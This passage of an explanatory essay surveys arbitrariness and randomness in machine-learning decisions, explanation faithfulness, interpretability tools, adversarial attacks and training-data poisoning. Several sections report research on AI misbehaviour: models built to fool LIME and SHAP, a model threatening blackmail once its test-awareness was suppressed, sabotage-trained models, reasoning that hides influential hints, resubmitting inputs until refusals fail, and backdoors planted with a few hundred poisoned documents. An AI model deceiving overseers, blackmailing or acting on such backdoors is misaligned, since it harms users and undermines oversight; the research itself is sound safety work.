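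These models sampled their tokens at temperature 1, so an "excluded" applicant was usually, but not always, rejected. Suppose each of ten employers uses a model that would call a certain applicant in 20% of runs. If the draws are independent, she has an 89% chance of at least one call. Under greedy decoding, all ten models could reject her every time. Part of the variation in the experiment may have come from the order of the two profiles, which the researchers swapped in half of the trials. To the extent that the variation came from sampling, random outputs made exclusion less complete.

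### Averaging and abstaining

One remedy for arbitrary decisions is to train many models and use the majority decision. Suppose independent training runs approve a certain applicant 60% of the time. A majority of 101 such models would approve her about 98% of the time. Two lenders that each trained 101 models and used the majority decision would therefore agree about her roughly 96% of the time, compared with 52% if each used a single model. Voting doesn't help when the runs split evenly on an applicant, because a 51 to 50 majority is as arbitrary as a single model's decision.

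Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain if self-consistency is too low. With a threshold of 0.75, about 86 of 100 models have to agree before the system makes a prediction. On Old Adult, individual random forests were wrong 17% of the time. With abstention, the system was wrong 8% of the time on the people it classified, and its error rate would have been close to 40% on the rest. On COMPAS, the same rule would leave almost half of the people without a prediction.

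The system can abstain less often if groups of models vote first and it then checks whether the groups agree. With this method, the error rate on Old Adult was 14%, so much of the gain in accuracy was lost. Somebody also has to decide the cases on which the system abstains. If a hurried official decides them, those decisions may also be arbitrary, without anyone measuring how arbitrary they are.

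Voting and abstaining treat like cases alike more reliably than a single model does, because the outcome depends less on one training run. They don't solve Creel and Hellman's problem and may make it worse. If every employer averages out the random variation from training, their decisions become more similar, and an applicant whom 60% of models reject is turned down almost everywhere.

### Drawing lots

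The opposite remedy is to add chance on purpose, as Jain, Creel and Wilson propose in a 2024 paper, *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. One way to do this is a weighted lottery. If 60 of 100 models rank Ann above Ben for a job, Ann has a 60% chance of getting it and Ben has a 40% chance. If ten employers have the same split and each follows the majority, all ten reject Ben. If they run independent lotteries instead, the chance that all ten reject him is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

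The lottery makes the employer's choices less accurate unless the models are evenly split. Suppose 60% of the models vote for Ann, and the probability that she is the better candidate is also 60%. Always choosing her is right 60% of the time, but the lottery is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the split is 90 to 10, always choosing the favourite is right 90% of the time and the lottery 82%. At 50 to 50, the two methods are equally accurate. The lottery therefore makes most sense for the close cases on which a system would otherwise abstain.

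Random ranking also has drawbacks for applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 people competed for jobs at 30 firms with one vacancy each, so half went without a job under every method. The people who were hired liked their jobs better when all firms used the same LLM, because the favored applicants had many offers to choose from. They did worst when firms ranked applicants completely at random. Random ranking also gave a larger advantage to people who sent more applications. Somebody who sent 30 was about seven times as likely to be hired as somebody who sent one, compared with about twice as likely under a shared LLM. These results count against independent lotteries, but the simulation did not include a weighted lottery, which would keep some of the models' information.

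The main objection to a lottery is that it can give two identical applicants different results. This conflicts with the legal ideal of treating like cases alike, although Cooper, Frankle and De Sa accept that judges vary in practice. A single fixed model seems to meet this ideal because it gives identical inputs the same decision, but two nearly identical people may still fall on opposite sides of its cut-off only because of the random seed used in training, and neither can find out.

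The objection to deciding by lot is weaker when the thing being allocated is scarce. If two equally qualified people want one job, giving them equal chances may be the closest an employer can come to treating them alike. A bank that could lend to both applicants doesn't have that justification for choosing between them by lot. The objection is stronger still when a court decides whom to detain, because no shortage forces it to treat two identical defendants differently.

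If the employer commits to a seed before the applications arrive and records the odds, an auditor can rerun the lottery and confirm that nobody altered it. Ben can then verify that he lost fairly at odds of 40%, but he still needs an explanation of the models to find out why his odds were 40%.

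## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Ben, who lost the job lottery at odds of 40%, can get an explanation of those odds from standard software in seconds. It is harder to find out whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the models compute. Researchers test this by changing a model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

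Nearly all these tests examine the fixed computation that turns an input into a score or a set of probabilities, rather than the random draw that picks an LLM's next token. Chance still matters, because many explanation methods use random numbers themselves.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The rule adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose a model's score is 0 with neither of two features, 10 with only A, 20 with only B, and 50 with both. A contributes 10 when added first and 30 when added second, so its share is 20. B contributes 20 when added first and 40 when added second, so its share is 30.

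| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A therefore receives 20 of the 50 points and B receives 30. For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only that group is present. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, each fraction is 1/2.

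The shares always add up to the whole difference, but they lose information. A and B together add 20 points more than they do separately, and the rule splits this bonus evenly. A model that gave 20 points for A and 30 for B, with no bonus, would have the same Shapley values. Losing A would lower an applicant's score by 30 points under the first model and 20 under the second, so she can't tell from the attribution what would happen if A changed.

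The software also needs a rule for what "without A" means, since a credit scorer can't run on an application with the income left blank. SHAP usually substitutes values from other people's records, and the choice of records can change each feature's share. The number of groups of features doubles with each added feature, so for many models SHAP samples the groups instead of checking them all.

LIME, the other well-known method, makes thousands of randomly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model, like the lender's points table, to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches and alters those. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that both LIME and SHAP assume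 that the model behaves almost linearly near the input.

### Different explanations of one fixed model

Because LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, two runs can explain the same decision differently. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs of LIME on the same case and the same 500-tree random forest selected different features and ranked even the top three in different orders. *GLIME* (2023) shows two random seeds producing notably different explanations of one image, although each run used 16,384 copies.

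According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, and a feature can count in favor of a prediction in one run and against it in another. Suppose a lender's model gives its highest scores to 50-year-olds and lower scores to everyone younger or older. The model's score for a 50-year-old applicant stays the same between runs, but the randomly altered copies of her application differ. If most of the copies happen to be younger, the fitted line slopes upward and age seems to help, while if most are older, the line slopes downward and age seems to hurt.

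*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing LIME's seed or choosing the altered copies of the input by a deterministic rule. This makes the explanation repeatable, but with a fixed seed the applicant no longer sees that other runs disagree, and she still doesn't know which explanation is right. *S-LIME* goes further by calculating how many copies are needed for a stable answer, and *GLIME* changes the sampling so that the copies stay closer to the original. *GLIME* also reports that LIME's explanations depend on the reference values it uses for the altered parts of the input. Those values aren't chosen at random, so fixing the seed can't remove their effect.

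### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers devised several tests that exposed deeper faults in explanation methods. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The explanation should then change completely, because the new network has learned nothing. Some methods passed, but some popular ones for highlighting the important pixels in a photograph produced much the same picture as before. They had mostly traced the outlines of the objects, which look like an explanation to anyone who expects the network to rely on objects.

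Other researchers applied several attribution methods to the same prediction and found that they often ranked the features differently. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the methods can disagree when they measure different things. Shapley's rule averages over groups of features, while LIME describes small changes around one case. A rejected applicant who receives only one ranking has no way to know whether another method would have ranked the features differently.

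The most worrying test involved models built to mislead. LIME's altered copies of an application often look unlike any real one, for instance by combining a high income with no job. A dishonest lender can train a detector to recognize these copies and have the model treat them differently. The model could, for example, reject real applicants because of their race but score the copies by income, so that LIME reports income as the reason. Researchers built models of this kind and often fooled both LIME and SHAP. The deception works even when the model's outputs aren't random, because the explanation methods test the model on inputs that differ from real applications.

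### Patterns inside a language model

Methods like LIME don't look inside the model. Researchers with access to an LLM's weights can study its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute to produce each token. A single number in such a list usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to closely approximate each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns "features", but they are parts of the network's internal state, not facts about an applicant. Another LLM can suggest what a pattern stands for by looking at the passages where it is active.

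Some researchers hoped that SAEs would produce a complete list of what a model represents, so that people could check, for example, that it never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether such a list is unique. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a pattern as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, 42% of the patterns were shared. On Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, SAEs with 131,000 patterns shared 30% of them.

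Some of the patterns that only one SAE found were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where else the pattern would appear. Its nearest counterpart in the second SAE responded to fragments of words, so an analyst with only the second SAE would have missed the first pattern.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, took this further with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a pattern reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of patterns reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model was smaller, the dictionary had only 16,384 patterns, and the matching rule was less strict. The design of the SAE matters as well:

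| SAE design | Share of the variation in activations it reproduces | Patterns found in nearly every run | Patterns found in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ReLU design | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among these designs, the more accurate ones were less reproducible. Longer training improved reproducibility at first, but with TopK about 8% of patterns still failed to recur after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues got around the trade-off by pooling patterns from several runs, building a new SAE from the ones that recurred most, and training it briefly. The new SAE reproduced the activations almost as accurately as a standard one.

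Removing the unstable patterns also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable patterns for every stable one, to make up for the unstable ones being active less than half as often. Most of the unstable patterns seem to respond to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many of the unstable patterns are different descriptions of the same thing. Two surveyors can describe every point on a flat field using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Similarly, the unstable patterns from one run together covered nearly the same range of activations as those from another. The researchers then built artificial data from 100 known patterns, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs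 recovered the other 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that patterns can be unstable because the same activations can be described in different ways, although the researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable pattern in a real LLM.

They also repeated the test with random weights. SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 still received descriptions that scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found in 2025 with other untrained models. A description can therefore score well even if the pattern doesn't reflect anything the model has learned. Recurrence did distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, because the stable patterns largely disappeared in the untrained model. Chance enters all these experiments through the training of the SAE. The LLM under study had fixed weights, and the experiments did not sample tokens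 from it.

### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Even a reliable list of patterns would not explain how one leads to another. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, map these connections in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They train a replacement for part of the LLM, made of patterns similar to an SAE's, and trace how strongly each active pattern raises or lowers the others and the scores of the possible next tokens. The result is an "attribution graph" for a single prompt.

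An 18-layer test model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to patterns for writing each word's first letter, which together raise the score of "DAG". When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some patterns estimate the total, while others encode that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combines these partial answers instead of working through the digits as schoolchildren do.

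These explanations are incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement alone in the 18-layer model, its most probable next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the final scores match exactly, then measure how much of the graph consists of known patterns rather than these unexplained corrections. In one representative graph, known patterns accounted for 80% of the direct influence on the important parts, but 61% by a stricter measure that counts only complete paths.

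A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers also cut away the less important parts. For another acronym, they report how the first measure falls as the graph shrinks:

| Parts left in the graph | Share of influence explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

This is the conflict between completeness and length that Suzuki and Wang describe, measured on a real model. The graphs also leave out why the model's attention layers move information from one word to another.

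A graph could explain most of the replacement's computation and still be wrong about the original, because two networks can reach the same result in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by changing a pattern inside the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. When they switched off one pattern and measured the effect on later ones, the rank correlation with the predicted influence was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they compared the replacement with the original directly, the effects of a change were similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that.

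Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "partially" show a model's internal steps. The graphs cover the model's fixed computation, so they can explain a token's probability but not why the random draw selected it.

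### Replacing one concept with another

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used interventions to study what a model has represented internally but not written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces their tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the scores of all possible tokens, now and later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which separates a general tendency to produce a word from its use in one sentence. For a new prompt, the lens ranks the words that the current activations make more likely.

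A list like this could be a by-product of the computation, so the researchers also edited the activations to see whether the model's answers changed. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an Anthropic model answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears on the lens's list although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

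In a larger experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the item's lens pattern for another item's from the same category, and in 88% of trials the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers. They then split a broader representation of each item into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the rest in 5%, although the readable part made up only 6% to 7% of the representation. This is good evidence that the model's answers depended on those patterns. The researchers measured how the model's probabilities ranked the answers, so random sampling could not have produced the result.

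The results are less reassuring for checking that a model is *not* using some piece of information. The readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. The model was using the language in both tasks, but the edit affected only one. The lens also works best for words that are single tokens, and its readings from the early layers are mostly noise. Race could therefore have played a part in a decision even if "race" is missing from the list.

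The words that do appear on the list can still help an auditor. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an email assistant finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in this test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. After the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The good result seems to have depended partly on the model recognizing the test. Repeating the original test with more random seeds would not have revealed this, because the recognition was part of the fixed computation.

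The lens also detected something wrong in a model that other researchers at Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. It listed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even for ordinary coding requests. However, this model had not been trained to defeat the lens, whereas the models that fooled LIME were built to do so.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and these steps look like a readable explanation of the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the steps mention what influenced the answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according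 to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a related experiment, they rewarded models during training for picking the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The models learned to exploit the hints, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate varied with the kind of hint but little with the size of the model.

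| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is classified. The table uses classifications by one LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, which detected an acknowledgment in 69.7% of all cases. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other LLMs, detected one in 82.6% of the same cases. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%, so it ranks seventh by Claude's classifications and first by the other method. This dependence on method makes Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 hard to compare with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported.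 Young also used more explicit hints, and the service may have updated the model between the two studies.

The experiment mainly concerns the fixed computation, because Young set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. But he used a commercial service, where a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer every time, and he asked each question only once without a hint. Some answers may therefore have switched to the hinted option because of rounding rather than the hint, in which case the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge. Each type of hint had 5,976 runs, so if 3% of the answers had switched this way (an invented figure), they would make up about 180 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table but only 180 of the 3,232 in the last. Repeating the questions without hints would show how large this error is.

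A company that hides a model's reasoning from its customers removes most of the evidence that a hint influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. These mentions were found by keyword search, so some may just repeat the question.

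Written reasoning can still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting sentences into models' reasoning reliably changed their answers. When asked afterwards, the models rarely acknowledged the influence. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that acknowledged it more often, did so in only 17.9% of cases when the inserted reasoning was extreme. The random draw matters here because one unusual token early in the reasoning can change the answer. The written steps record the results of the draws, which the graph of a single token doesn't. But even a complete record of the draws omits any hint that influenced the probabilities without appearing in the text.

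People who want to monitor models can reply that reasoning only needs to reveal dangerous plans, not every influence. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. He also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor might therefore catch a larger share of the influences that matter than of influences overall. It is uncertain how long such monitoring will remain possible, and OpenAI found the reasoning of its September 2026 model harder to monitor.

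### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop relying on separate explanations for high-stakes decisions such as loans and bail. She argues that an explanation that agreed with a model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin would use a model simple enough for people to read directly, like the lender's points table, so that the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself.

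Simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, on tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as income or missed payments. Rudin and colleagues found that a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Such results are less surprising if a task has thousands of equally accurate models, as Marx and colleagues' experiments on predictive multiplicity suggest, because some of those models may well be simple.

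A pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be unreadable and inaccurate. The best image classifiers are large neural networks. Suzuki and Wang noted that there were no good text generators before large models, which suggests that text needs large networks too. Rudin's advice therefore suits the credit scorer much better than the chatbot.

Even for the credit scorer, people can misread a readable model. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues studied neural additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each feature with a small neural network and add them up:

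f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the small network for feature i. In a yes-or-no task, the answer is yes if the total is at least 0. Since each contribution depends on one feature, people can plot it as a curve and see, for example, whether a longer credit history helps. But they usually draw the curve through a sample of points, so it can miss sharp dips between them. In an example based on a credit dataset from the company FICO, one feature alone seems to guarantee a positive decision, but small changes in either of two others can reverse it.

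The additive design makes it possible to prove which features are enough to guarantee a decision. Suppose an applicant's total is 3 points above the cut-off. Small changes to her income could lower it by up to 6 points, to her repayment record by up to 4, and to her age and years in work by up to 1 each. Holding only her income constant doesn't guarantee approval, because the other three could still lower the total by 6. If her repayment record is also held constant, the rest can lower it by only 2, so approval is certain. No smaller set works, because income has the largest possible effect. Once verifiers have bounded each small network's effect, a computer can rank the features and find the smallest set by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. With 50 features this takes about six further checks, whereas an ordinary network may need a number of checks that grows exponentially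 with the number of features.

A readable model can still fail, as officials found in a welfare pilot. Readability helps people notice that a rule is unfair or based on faulty data, but they have to look for the fault and have the power to correct it. A rejected loan applicant can read the model and still not know why the lender uses it instead of an equally accurate one that would have approved her.

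## Experiments with attacks and tampered training data

Random tests mostly find common failures and can miss the rare ones that attackers look for. A model that handles nearly every ordinary picture or request correctly can still fail badly when attacked. Randomness could help either side, since a defender may use it to confuse attackers and an attacker may keep trying until a random draw produces a failure.

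### Tiny changes to a picture

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains these errors without invoking randomness, and its explanation also applies to models that are not neural networks.

Take a linear image classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, like the lender's points table. A color picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, here between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the classifier answers "cat" if the total is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. An attacker who knows the weights changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by

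0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 3.07

A cat image that scored 2 now scores about −1, so the classifier labels it "dog". Each of the 3,072 changes is too small to see, but they all push the score in the same direction. In general, the score can move by the size of the change times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. The same change to each input would move the score by only 0.003 in a credit scorer with three inputs and weights of the same size.

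Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.06. A tester who added random noise to the cat image would almost never see the error, however many times they tried.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they altered the digits, the error rate rose to 99%. The alterations changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. They then trained neural networks in several ways to recognize all ten digits, and attacked each network with altered digits.

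| Training examples | Errors on altered digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 89.4% |
| Digits with every pixel changed by the full amount, up or down at random | 86.2% |
| Digits with every pixel changed by a random amount up to the limit | 90.4% |
| Ordinary digits and adversarial examples | 17.9% |

Training on random noise hardly helped, as expected from the arithmetic. Training on adversarial examples helped a great deal, but this experiment used only one method of attack, and the network was still very confident when it was wrong.

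Retraining with another seed also offers little defense. Goodfellow and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same altered picture often fooled classifiers with different designs or different training data.

The linear argument fully explains why fixed linear classifiers have adversarial examples, but it is disputed for the deep networks people use, where the cause is only partly understood. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around a picture. In the networks it examined, the path from a picture to its altered version crossed more boundaries between linear regions than a path in a random direction.

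Training for robustness still reduces accuracy. Kaulen's image classifier became much less accurate when he trained it to withstand larger changes to the images, though even those changes, about 0.03 per pixel value, are hard for people to notice. He also used small pictures from a standard benchmark and precisely defined attacks.

### Voting over noisy copies

Noise does help against attacks when the system uses randomized smoothing. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives.

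The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed label cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

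An attack's size, for comparison with this radius, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 0.01 gives a size of 0.55, so the guarantee would cover an attack as large as the one on the cat.

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. A small alteration moves the cloud only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay the same. If there are only two labels, a winning share of 90% can fall no lower than 78% at a distance of 0.25 and 61% at 0.5. At 0.64 it can fall to 50%, and the label could change.

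The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so smoothing can protect networks too large for the verifiers available in 2019. Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs.

| Size of alteration | Right label, with guarantee | Right label on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

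An alteration of size 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. More noise protects against larger alterations but makes the photographs harder to recognize. Without smoothing, D'Amour and colleagues' versions of the same kind of network were right about 76% of the time.

Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them. To guarantee the label of one photograph, Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of it through the network, which took 110 seconds. The guarantee had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Producing a label without a guarantee took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

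The ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic, because the most probable label over all possible noise is a fixed property of the picture and the classifier. The system draws random numbers only because it can't compute the vote exactly. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no decisions, and R is the distance from the picture to the boundary between "cat" and "dog".

### Whether random defenses work because they are random

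Other researchers hoped that unpredictability would stop attackers. One defense transformed each picture at random before classifying it, and its inventors reported that this made the network "much more robust". *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how later researchers overcame this defense by including the same random transformations in their attack. Several other random defenses failed in similar ways. The randomness had made the weak points harder to find but had not removed them.

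Randomness may even help an attacker who can keep trying. If a random classifier labels an altered picture correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting all of 100 independent attempts right. The attacker can submit the same picture each time, without learning anything from the failures. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Models that refuse a request on some runs but not others have the same weakness.

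A fixed seed removes this advantage, because a picture that fails once will always fail. Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed-seed versions of three defenses on small photographs. With randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust to a single attack when the system used five or more noisy copies of each picture. When the attacker could resubmit pictures, the random version did worse, even with the usual 100 copies. A second defense, which adds noise and then refines the picture, was almost equally robust in both versions.

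The third defense uses an image-generating model to clean a noisy copy of the picture. With fresh noise each time, it labeled 88% of attacked pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when the system alternated between two patterns and 88% with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the cleaning, not the randomness, provides most of the protection. That is reasonable, but a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that a fixed seed does not reduce robustness. A system that alternates between patterns is also still nondeterministic for its users, who can get different labels by sending the same picture twice. The 88% may also be too high, because a standard attack works less well when the noise keeps changing.

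With a fixed seed, randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the noise, although Lucas and colleagues found no practical loss of robustness in their tests. They also acknowledge that randomness can help against attackers who see only the model's outputs and search for a weakness step by step.

Deterministic defenses can mislead testers too. Lucas and colleagues examined one that leaves the network's weak points in place but disrupts the usual method of finding them. In small slices of the space around each picture, a single run of that method found 63% of the known vulnerable pictures, while checking points on a regular grid found 95%. On an undefended network, a single run of the usual method found 92%. The fixed output made the grid check simple, because the testers needed to try each point only once. But they would think to use a grid only if they already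 suspected that the usual method was failing.

### A few hundred documents

Attackers can also interfere before a model is trained, because LLM developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. Somebody who poisons web pages controls only a tiny part of the data, unlike the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about undetectable backdoors, which controlled all of the training.

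Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training text. If that were, say, 0.1%, attacks would become harder as models grew, because larger models learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

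The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The result held across three training seeds for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents. The researchers tested the models at temperature 1, so the backdoor worked even when tokens were sampled randomly.

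They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Producing gibberish is a nuisance and easy to measure, but a backdoor that makes a model do something complicated may need more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, though in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model, so applying the constant number of documents to commercial models is an extrapolation.

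In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt triggered the harmful command.

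| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text that occurs in the user's own request | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker must place in front of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor from pretraining can survive clean later training and lead to a harmful action. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and without a trigger they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

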